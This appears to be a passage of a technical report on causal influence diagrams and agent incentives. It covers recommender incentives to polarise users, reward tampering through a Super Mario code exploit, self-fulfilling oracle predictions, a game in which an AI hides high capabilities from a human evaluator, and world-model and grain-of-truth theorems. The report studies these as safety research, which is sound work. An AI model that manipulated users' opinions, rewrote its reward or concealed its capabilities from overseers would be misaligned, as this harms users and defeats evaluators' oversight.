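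### Rewarding predicted clicks

The recommender's incentive to change opinions depends on two arrows, from posts to influenced opinions and from influenced opinions to clicks. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) observes that designers can do little about the effect of posts on opinions but can change the objective. In the redesign, a separately trained model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user with their original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for these predicted clicks instead of real ones.

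The utility node now has arrows from the posts and from the model of the original opinions, but none from the influenced opinions. No directed path leads from posts through influenced opinions to utility, so by the proof above there is no instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. With the illustrative numbers, the predictor scores the balanced feed 10 and the polarising feed 6, so the recommender chooses the balanced one. If the user's opinions changed for some other reason, the recommender's reward would still be 10. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that the user is likely to enjoy.

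The redesign also removes the value of information of the user's original opinions. The recommender's reward depends on those opinions only through the model of them, which it already observes, so it gains nothing by finding out more about the user.

However, Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor must not include the effects of opinion change. Suppose designers train it on users who are well into a long series of posts. Many who saw the polarising feed have become extreme and click on 15 posts in a hundred, so the predictor assigns that feed 15 clicks per hundred posts. The recommender polarises its users again, although the diagram is correct and the recommender still has no incentive to influence their opinions. To prevent this, they suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

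The same thing happens in the actor-critic method, a common design for reinforcement learning in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the diagram has no path from the state that the action produces to that score. But the critic has learned which actions lead to high reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. Everitt, Fox and colleagues use this case to show that a single-decision analysis can miss such behaviour when another part of the system is also adapting.

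A system can also change a variable as a side effect. Suppose moderate users click on a third, sensational feed 12 times in a hundred, and the feed also makes them extreme. The redesigned recommender would choose it for the 12 predicted clicks and polarise people without gaining anything from their new opinions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a broader "impact incentive" that covers side effects as well as instrumental control. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* raises a similar concern about proxies. If influencing one variable tends to require the same decisions as influencing a second, the lack of an incentive to influence the second gives little protection.

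### Restoring a missing arrow

The redesign's diagram has no arrow from influenced opinions to the predictor. This is correct if the designers train the predictor once and never change it. Now suppose that the company retrains it on recent clicks, including clicks from users whose opinions the feed has already shifted, and that the recommender's reward comes from the retrained version. The diagram then needs a node for the retrained predictor, with an arrow into it from influenced opinions, and a directed path appears:

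posts → influenced opinions → retrained predictor → predicted clicks

The diagram now admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. Let w be the share of the new training data that comes from users who have been on the recommender's chosen feed, and suppose the predictor learns the average click rate for its mixture of users. If the recommender chooses the balanced feed, everyone stays moderate and the prediction is still 10. If it chooses the polarising feed, the prediction is 6(1 − w) + 15w.

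| Share of data from users on the chosen feed | Balanced feed earns | Polarising feed earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 |

The polarising feed becomes optimal when w is above 4/9. An analyst using the old diagram could still prove that the incentive is absent from every model compatible with it, but the real system is no longer one of those models.

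At 20 per cent, the recommender chooses the balanced feed, but the incentive still formally exists. If users became extreme while the feed stayed balanced, the prediction would fall from 10 to 8.8, so the recommender gains by keeping them moderate. The tests establish whether an incentive can be present but not how strong it is, which Carey lists as a limitation. They also don't show the incentive's direction.

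An analyst may also omit an arrow because it does not show up in the data. In the original recommender, moderate users always see the balanced feed and extreme users the polarising one, so the only recorded click rates are 10 and 15. These fit a diagram in which posts affect clicks directly and opinions have no effect. Everitt and colleagues give a minimal example in which a variable X copies the decision D, and utility is either X + D or 2D. Both versions produce the same data under every policy, but only the version with X + D has an instrumental control incentive on X. An analyst would have to intervene on X to tell them apart.

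### Why missing arrows are worse than surplus ones

The two kinds of mistake have asymmetric effects. If we add an arrow to a diagram, every numerical model that was compatible with the diagram still is, because a function can ignore one of its inputs. If the new arrow does not point into the decision, the agent also has the same policies to choose from. The new diagram then admits every incentive that the old one did, provided the incentive's definition still applies.

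An extra arrow between non-decision nodes can cause only false alarms about unwanted incentives. If the true diagram admits an incentive to manipulate opinions, so does any diagram that adds such arrows to it. A missing arrow can make the test rule out a real incentive by removing the only path from the decision through a variable to utility. A reversed arrow is both a missing arrow and an extra one, so it can cause either error.

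In this report's terms, a diagram's hypothesis class is the set of all numerical models compatible with it. Unnecessary arrows enlarge the class without excluding the true model, as extra features did for Milli and colleagues' robot. A diagram is misspecified if it omits the arrow for a real effect.

The advice to add arrows when in doubt applies only to incentives that designers want to rule out. Suppose they want an AI system to respond to a shutdown button, and their diagram has an arrow from the button to a signal that the system observes. If the button's wire is broken, the arrow shouldn't be there, and the diagram admits a response incentive that the real system cannot have. Even a correct diagram that admits the incentive shows only that some model compatible with it has the incentive, so the system might still not respond to the button.

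False alarms are also a problem. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledged in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that the tests can overestimate incentives. They expected this to be rare, because a theorem about ordinary causal graphs shows that almost all probability distributions have the dependences that the graph permits. But those dependences can be far too small to matter. An analyst who drew every possible arrow would never miss one, but would get a positive result for every variable between the decision and the utility.

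### What the agent can observe

Arrows into the decision need separate treatment because adding one gives the agent new policies. Everitt and colleagues' fairness example shows how this can produce errors in both directions. A university predicts applicants' grades with a model that observes their high school. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, which affects the quality of their education and, through it, their grade.

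The diagram admits a response incentive on race, because a change of race could change the school and therefore the prediction. Race has no value of information, since it adds nothing to the prediction once the school is an input. If the university hides the school from the model, the response incentive disappears and race gains value of information, because access to it could now improve the model's predictions. An analyst who wrongly believed that the school was hidden would miss the response incentive and see a value of information that does not exist.

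This kind of mistake cannot affect the instrumental control test, because a directed path that starts at the decision cannot return to it and so never includes an information link. If the test rules out an incentive, nothing the agent observes before deciding can create it.

When the test is positive, though, observations can determine what the agent does. Suppose the polarising feed shifts only a third of users, and the recommender is rewarded for real clicks. If it has to show everyone the same feed, it chooses the balanced one, which averages 10 clicks per hundred posts against 9 for the polarising one. If it can observe who is persuadable, it shows those users the polarising feed and everyone else the balanced one, for an average of about 11.7. An agent might also acquire an observation that the diagram leaves out, as a poker player does by peeking at another player's cards.

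### A correct diagram and an optimal agent

To predict behaviour, an analyst needs a correct diagram and a trained agent that is close to optimal for the utility in the diagram. The proof that no path means no incentive holds for every policy, so even a badly trained agent cannot gain utility through a variable that passes the test, but it may still influence that variable. For example, if a company trains a recommender on real clicks and then switches to predicted clicks with very little retraining, the recommender might continue to polarise users, although this now gives it a utility of 6 instead of 10.

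An agent may also have false beliefs, and Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true. A recommender that wrongly believed its predictor would soon be retrained might start shifting opinions in preparation. An analyst would need a diagram of the recommender's beliefs to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an outsider can infer about an AI system from its behaviour, but assumes that a well-specified structural causal model represents the system's beliefs about the world.

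The 2019 paper calls perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic" but defends it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. This is reasonable, but an arrow missing from the diagram can become more dangerous as the agent gets closer to optimal. In the retraining example, a weak recommender might never discover that shifting opinions raises its future score, but a better one would.

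### When designers know the diagram

Everitt and colleagues state that the causal relationships must be known. They argue that this difficulty is common to all causal models but less serious here, because the relationships often follow directly from how designers built the agent and its objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise describes the analysis as showing what an agent has an incentive to do "given a causal graph".

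The reply is strongest for arrows that engineers create or remove themselves, because they know which inputs they give the recommender and which number they use as its reward. They do not need to know exactly how posts affect opinions, because a single missing arrow breaks a path. In the redesign, they can draw the uncertain arrow from posts to opinions and still rule out the incentive, as long as they are sure that nothing leads from opinions to the reward.

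That condition covers more than the code that computes the reward. Another team might retrain the predictor, or managers might adjust it after users complain. Either change would create a path from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, and the recommender's designers may not know about it.

Stuart Armstrong's oracle design, which the 2019 paper analyses, also depends on how people behave. A question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers has an incentive to make its answers come true. If it is widely trusted and predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and cause the bankruptcy. In Armstrong's design, a coin flip decides whether people read each answer. If they do, the system's reward is 0 whatever happens, and if they don't, it later earns a reward if the answer was right. Fixing the reward at 0 removes the arrow from the world to the reward, and leaving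 the answer unread removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The first can be programmed, but the second requires that nobody looks at an answer meant to stay unread before the reward arrives.

The reply is weakest for an agent that can find effects its designers did not intend. The 2019 paper mentions that in one Super Mario game, the right sequence of button presses makes the console run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its reward without finishing the game. Although the designers built the reward, they would have drawn no arrow from the controller to the code that computes it.

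When the structure is uncertain, the 2019 paper suggests repeating the analysis for several possible diagrams, which is easy because the tests are simple. If every diagram rules out an unwanted instrumental control incentive, the conclusion holds as long as at least one of them contains all the real arrows. This is again a realizability assumption, applied to a list of diagrams, and it is weaker than assuming that a single chosen diagram is right.

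Carey reports that few researchers have used these incentive concepts in practical experiments, and suggests that the knowledge the concepts require may be one reason. To stop a recommender from manipulating preferences, designers need to know either how the system represents that manipulation or how users' preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. Carey cites work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which a changed objective reduced how much a recommender altered its users' preferences. However, they showed this only in a toy model whose causal structure they had written themselves.

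## Whether the causal graph can be learned instead of assumed

Designers who are unsure of a causal diagram could try to learn it by experiment. Incentive analysis requires knowing which variables are decisions and which are utilities, as well as where the arrows go. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds all of these. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

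### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. This choice, D, affects its position, X, but a quarter of the time the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time.

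Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its parents. X's mechanism is the chance of slipping, U's is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and D's is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can intervene on X by picking up the mouse once and moving it, or on X's mechanism by changing the ice for every trial, so that the mouse can learn about the change. If the mouse then slips three-quarters of the time, it will start going left.

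The algorithm has three steps:

1. Take every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed and vary the first. If the distribution of the second changes, draw an arrow between them.
2. Look at each arrow from one mechanism to another, say from W's to V's. Mark it as terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W has no effect on its children, but stops responding when V has no effect on its own children.
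3. Wherever there is a terminal arrow from W's mechanism to V's, label W a utility and V a decision. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese. It would have no reason to adapt to the ice if its own position no longer affected whether it found the cheese, so the arrow from X's mechanism is not terminal. The arrow from U's mechanism is terminal, because U has no children and the mouse would stop responding to the cheese's location only if its choice had no effect. The algorithm therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and treats X as only a means to U.

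Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each;
- agents maximize expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms;
- an agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one;
- only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows;
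- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The experimenter also needs a list of variables and a way to measure and set each one. These conditions are much easier to meet in a software simulation than in an experiment on how posts change people's opinions. Assistance games violate the first assumption because the human and the robot share one utility, so the algorithm treats them as a single agent.

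The experiments must also give the system a chance to adapt. A thermostat doesn't change if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They also count a reinforcement learning system and its training process together as an agent, but usually not the trained policy alone. To test such a system, an experimenter would have to retrain it after each intervention.

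### How the choice of variables changes the graph

Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If a modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings as variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. The thermometer is only a means to correct readings. The algorithm instead labels the thermometer a decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and a utility if the modeller leaves out only correctness. Each diagram is reasonable for the variables it contains, and Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the modeller's choice of variables.

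*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in only one version. The 2024 paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

Adding mechanisms can still expose an ambiguity in an ordinary diagram. The diagram of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks looks the same whether or not the predictor has learned the effects of changing opinions. With mechanisms added, the difference appears as an arrow from the mechanism of influenced opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive tests are reliable only if no mechanisms other than those of decisions have incoming arrows.

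### What an agent must know to cope with change

The algorithm finds a diagram by changing the environment and watching how agents respond. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must already know to respond well. Their theorem has the following premises:

- There is a fixed set of environment variables, each with finitely many values, which includes every common cause. The agent may observe only some of them.
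- The agent makes one decision. The decision affects utility directly, but it does not affect any environment variable that influences utility.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities of the environment variables.
- The shifts are all local interventions on these variables and all random mixtures of such interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f ignores the other variables. For example, it might fix the value or add 1 to it.
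- After every shift, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible. It may know which shift has happened, but it doesn't get to retrain.

If δ is 0, then for almost all environments the agent's policies determine the exact causal graph of every variable that directly or indirectly affects utility, along with all the probabilities. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow linearly with δ, though it may lack arrows for weak effects. "Almost all" excludes special cases, such as when a variable changes how much utility varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low under these shifts.

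The proof recovers the model by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must predict whether a patient it cannot see has a fever, and it scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Infection causes a fever 80 per cent of the time. An observer knows the scoring rule but not the 80 per cent figure.

The observer first considers a shift that infects every patient, under which the agent predicts a fever. The observer then mixes this with a second shift, in which every patient is infected but a drug removes any fever. If the first shift happens with probability q and the second otherwise, the chance of a fever is 0.8q. An optimal agent changes its answer when this chance is 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625. The observer can then calculate the fever rate as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

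The observer then does the same for patients without the infection. If their fever rate differs, infection must affect fever. The general proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards in this way. If regret can be as high as 0.05, the agent may change its answer anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer's estimate will be between 0.76 and 0.84.

To predict the fever rate well after everyone is infected, the agent must know whether infection causes fever or the reverse. The correlation between them is not enough, because either direction could produce it. If fever made people more prone to infection, infecting everyone would leave the fever rate unchanged.

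Richens and Everitt tested this method of recovering a model on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. They measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the agent's regret.

### Agents that reach many goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover most reinforcement learning, where actions change the environment and so affect later rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers this case by varying the goal instead of the environment.

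The result assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the agent sees the whole state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences, where a step might be reaching a state or taking an action there. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

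Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of it with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Both require it to try the action, say, 100 times, returning to the same state after each try. The first goal is to reach the chosen next state at most k times, and the second is to reach it more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. If the action leads to the chosen state with probability P = 0.3, an optimal agent pursues the second goal while k is below 30 and the first once k reaches 30, so an observer can infer P from the value of k at which the agent switches.

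With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when P is 0.5. For a rare event with P = 0.01, such as catastrophe C in the earlier three-outcome example, the bound is about 0.021. This is larger than P, so the estimate could be zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a fairly competent agent knows the catastrophe can happen. Even an optimal agent need not learn the probabilities at all if it pursues only goals for the next step.

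Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The recovered probabilities still had low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle.

Richens and Everitt also cite evidence from a language-model architecture. In a 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the network formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. The experiment shows that the network represented the current state of the board, whereas the theorem concerns the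 probabilities of what happens next.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of the state. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as ambiguous, since people use it for anything from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan.

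Reaching new goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. For example, if two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one affects the other. It would need to know this only if someone intervened on one of them.

### Whether this justifies assuming a correct model

Richens and Everitt think their result answers the common complaint that causal methods in AI safety require models that are too hard to learn. If an agent performs well under a wide enough range of shifts, it must have learned such a model, and designers could in principle extract it. The theorem also implies that an agent with a badly wrong model will perform badly under at least one of the shifts. This supports the correct-model assumption for very capable agents, but only once someone has specified the variables, the shifts and the utility.

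The choice of variables matters because the theorem covers only those on the list. Richens and Everitt say that the shifts they consider do not include changes to the set of variables. An agent could meet every premise of the theorem and still have no model of something the list omits, such as whether the air stays breathable.

The range of shifts is very demanding. For the recommender, it would include setting people's hidden opinions to any value, which nobody could test. An agent that does well only under the shifts its designers tried may have learned only part of the graph. Richens and Everitt expect that some causal knowledge could still be recovered in this case. An agent that is much smaller than its world may not be able to handle every shift.

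Learning the causal graph does not ensure that the utility function is correct, because regret measures success at the objective the agent was given. Carey's faulty robot could have a perfect causal model of the paths and the shutdown button and still ignore the button, because its error is in the reward function.

Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same extraction procedure recovers that model with the same error bound, even if the model is false. A designer who has only the policy, and no evidence that it succeeds in the real environment, therefore can't tell whether the extracted model is true.

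### Games in which the players have different diagrams

An agent's false model may include false beliefs about other agents. Causal diagrams with several agents usually assume that everyone has the same correct beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption. (A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram.)

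In their example, a human tests whether an AI is honest about its capabilities, which are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The human can see the true level. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

But the AI thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can't see their true level. It believes deployment is worth 1 to the human if its capabilities are low and −5 if they are high. Given these beliefs, always reporting low capabilities is a good policy. Even a human who expected this would deploy the AI, because the expected value of deployment is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

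The AI therefore hides its capabilities when they are high, and the human sees the lie and doesn't deploy the AI. The AI gets −1 and the human gets 0, although honesty would have given each 1. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes it is playing, so an analyst who used either diagram alone would not predict it.

Foxabbott and colleagues combine each diagram with a description of what every player believes, including beliefs about the other players' beliefs. Here the AI is certain of a false description, so its beliefs lack a grain of truth, meaning they give the true description zero probability. The usual theory derives everyone's beliefs from a common prior, but no common prior can produce both the AI's beliefs and the human's. To match the AI's beliefs, the prior would have to give the true description zero probability, and the human could then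 never have come to believe it.

They prove that such games have Nash equilibria under certain conditions, but consider these a poor guide to behaviour because an equilibrium may require the AI to expect random choices from a human it believes to be rational. They instead limit how many layers of beliefs about beliefs each player has. At the deepest layer, the other players' policies are fixed, so finding the best response is an ordinary decision problem. An analyst solves that problem first, then works back up to the real game.

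This method can predict what misinformed agents will do, but the analyst now has to know what everyone believes about the diagram as well as the true diagram itself. Foxabbott and colleagues note that the "true" diagram can also stand for the analyst's own beliefs, in which case it may be wrong too.

### Fitting a wrong graph to correct data

In economics, Ran Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016) models a decision-maker who has accurate data but the wrong causal graph. The decision-maker knows the true long-run frequencies of several variables, including what earlier decision-makers did, and fits the graph to them by multiplying together the correct probability of each variable given its supposed parents. Among all the distributions the graph allows, this product has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, as in Berk's theorem.

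One of the examples in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017) is the "Dieter's Dilemma", about someone deciding whether to take a dietary product. The following version uses illustrative numbers. Half of all people are healthy, and a supplement has no effect on this. A chemical in the blood is at a normal level if a person is healthy or takes the supplement, and is otherwise abnormal. The true graph is

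supplement → chemical ← health

but the dieter believes in

supplement → chemical → health

Suppose a quarter of people take the supplement. The chemical is then normal in 62.5 per cent of people, and 80 per cent of those are healthy. Nobody with an abnormal level is healthy. The supplement guarantees a normal level, so the dieter expects an 80 per cent chance of being healthy with it. Without it, the chance of a normal level is a half, so the dieter expects a 40 per cent chance. The supplement appears to raise the chance of being healthy by 40 percentage points, but it has no effect on health.

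More data of the same kind won't help, because the frequencies are already exact. The data contain evidence against the dieter's graph, since people who take the supplement are no healthier than those who don't. But the dieter never makes this comparison, because in that graph the supplement affects health only through the chemical.

The size of the mistake depends on how many people take the supplement. If a share α take it, its apparent benefit is 0.5/(1 + α), which falls from 0.5 when almost nobody takes it to 0.25 when everybody does. The benefit appears smaller because a normal level is weaker evidence of health when more people get it from the supplement. If being healthy is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.4, people are indifferent when exactly a quarter of them take it. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, in which choices are optimal given beliefs that those choices help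 to produce.

The dieter's forecasts are still correct on average. A quarter of people expect an 80 per cent chance of being healthy and the rest expect 40 per cent, which averages to the true 50 per cent. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2016), Spiegler proves that a decision-maker's forecasts are guaranteed to be free of systematic bias if and only if the graph is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable are also linked by an arrow. The dieter's graph is perfect because no variable in it has two direct causes.

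Checking average forecasts would therefore miss the dieter's mistake, but an intervention of the kind Richens and Everitt consider would expose it. If a drug gave everyone a normal chemical level, the dieter would expect 80 per cent of people to be healthy, but only 50 per cent would be, the same as before.

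## Why an agent inside its world cannot hold a full model of it

Spiegler's dieter has the wrong causal graph but could in principle swap it for the right one. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent in the physical world cannot do the same with its model of the whole world, because the agent is part of what it has to model. They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. The game does not contain him, so he never has to think about himself. Standard theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei. They also imagine Emmy, an embedded agent, who acts on the world she lives in, is made of the same materials as the rest of it, and takes up only a small part of it. There are several separate reasons to think that her model of the world must be incomplete.

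### The world is bigger than the agent

Emmy cannot store a fully detailed description of her world. The description would have to include her own memory, and a complete copy of that memory would fill it, leaving no room for the rest of the world. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A world that consists of this memory and one more bit has twice as many, so the memory cannot have a different state for each state of the world.

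This proves that Emmy cannot keep a full record of the world's current state, but she might still have a correct hypothesis about the world, because a short description can generate a very large object. A few lines of code can print the digits of π forever, and a program can even contain its own source code, using a standard trick called quining. If the laws of physics and the world's starting conditions are simple enough, Emmy could write them down, although she could not work out most of what follows from them.

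### Predictions that change what they predict

In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone must map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else, so every possible map is wrong. More memory or a faster computer would not help the mapmaker. Similarly, if an agent could read a prediction of its own next action and always did the opposite, the prediction would be wrong no matter what predictor made it.

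In this argument, the prediction is definite and reaches someone who will defy it. A map that the mapmaker locks in a drawer could still be correct. Suppose the mapmaker instead announces a probability p that the builders will build the road north, and they then do so with probability f(p). If f is continuous, some p satisfies f(p) = p, so that forecast is accurate. For instance, if f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 1/2 is accurate. But if the builders build north whenever p is below 1/2 and south otherwise, f jumps from 1 to 0 and no forecast is accurate.

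Self-knowledge can cause trouble even for an agent whose model is complete and correct. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant also describe, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent and its world are each a few lines of code, and the agent can read both. It searches for proofs of how much each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would pay more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

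In logic, a false statement implies anything, so if the agent will take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that proved this statement would take the $5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a long enough search always finds a proof of it. The agent then takes the $5 instead of the $10 even though it has an exact description of its world, so realizability would not be enough for an embedded agent even if it held.

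### Agents that model each other

Emmy's world may also contain agents as complex as she is. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself. This is the argument from size again, and it has the same gap, since two programs can each contain the other's source code. But they cannot predict each other by running that code, because each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

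Agents can sometimes predict each other without simulation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other player does, so each can predict that a selfish and rational opponent will defect. Prediction is much harder in games where the best move depends on what the other player will do.

### When realizability contradicts itself

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, each updating beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule and playing a best response to those beliefs. They proved that if every player's prior gives some probability to the others' actual strategies, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

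In a game, each player's strategy depends on its prior, and the other players' priors have to allow for that strategy. It may therefore be impossible for every player's prior to have a grain of truth at once. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with machine learning, where realizability may be unrealistic but is usually at least consistent.

Some small classes of strategies contain their own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

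In the game of matching pennies, two rounds can be enough to rule out every hypothesis a player considers. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each considers two hypotheses about the other, "always heads" with probability 0.6 and "always tails" with probability 0.4. In the first round, the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. Each is now certain that the other will repeat its move forever, so both show tails in the second round. The mismatcher has now seen heads followed by tails, which both of its hypotheses rule out.

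Adding the missing strategy only moves the problem to the other player. Suppose the mismatcher had given "heads once, then tails forever" a probability of 0.4, "always tails" 0.4 and "always heads" 0.2. It would still show tails first. After seeing heads, it would consider tails twice as likely as heads in the next round, so it would show heads. The matcher, who was certain of tails, would then see an outcome it had considered impossible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which each addition to one player's hypotheses can change that player's best strategy, which may then fall outside the other player's hypotheses. To avoid this, the class of strategies the players consider must already contain the best responses to beliefs about that class.

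John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that such a class must give something up. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result, no class can have all of these properties in games like matching pennies:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Symmetry: a simple change to any strategy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the class.
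- Purity: for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

To sketch the clash, suppose the class contains the matcher's nearly best response. By purity, it also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves this response might have made. By symmetry, it contains a mismatcher strategy that always plays the opposite of the deterministic strategy's move. A matcher who learned to predict this opponent would start winning, but the deterministic strategy loses to it every round.

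### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

Leike and colleagues found a very large class with a grain of truth by letting every agent consult a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle answers questions about programs that don't consult it, and a reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that do.

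A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that the program outputs 1 on that input is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where the oracle may answer at random. Randomizing at the threshold would also have solved the mapmaker's problem with the builders who switch direction at 1/2.

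An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, a and b. Let V(a) and V(b) be their expected values on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the answer is yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, both actions are optimal, and the oracle's random answer makes the agent randomize. That is what matching pennies requires, since in equilibrium each player is indifferent between heads and tails.

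The optimal agent is therefore also a program that consults the oracle. The class of all such programs contains every computable strategy, and Leike and colleagues prove that it also contains optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the class, including priors that give simple programs more weight. These agents can assign nonzero probability to each other's strategies without contradiction.

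Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class lacks purity. One of its randomizing strategies works through a list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle for what program number t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action that this strategy would never take.

A 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young also seems to rule out the result. If the payoffs in matching pennies include small random real numbers, a player's two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and they do not learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real numbers in the payoffs. Some programs never produce an output, and the oracle can assign their missing probability to either answer. This gives it enough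 influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal, as the solution requires.

### What the oracle costs

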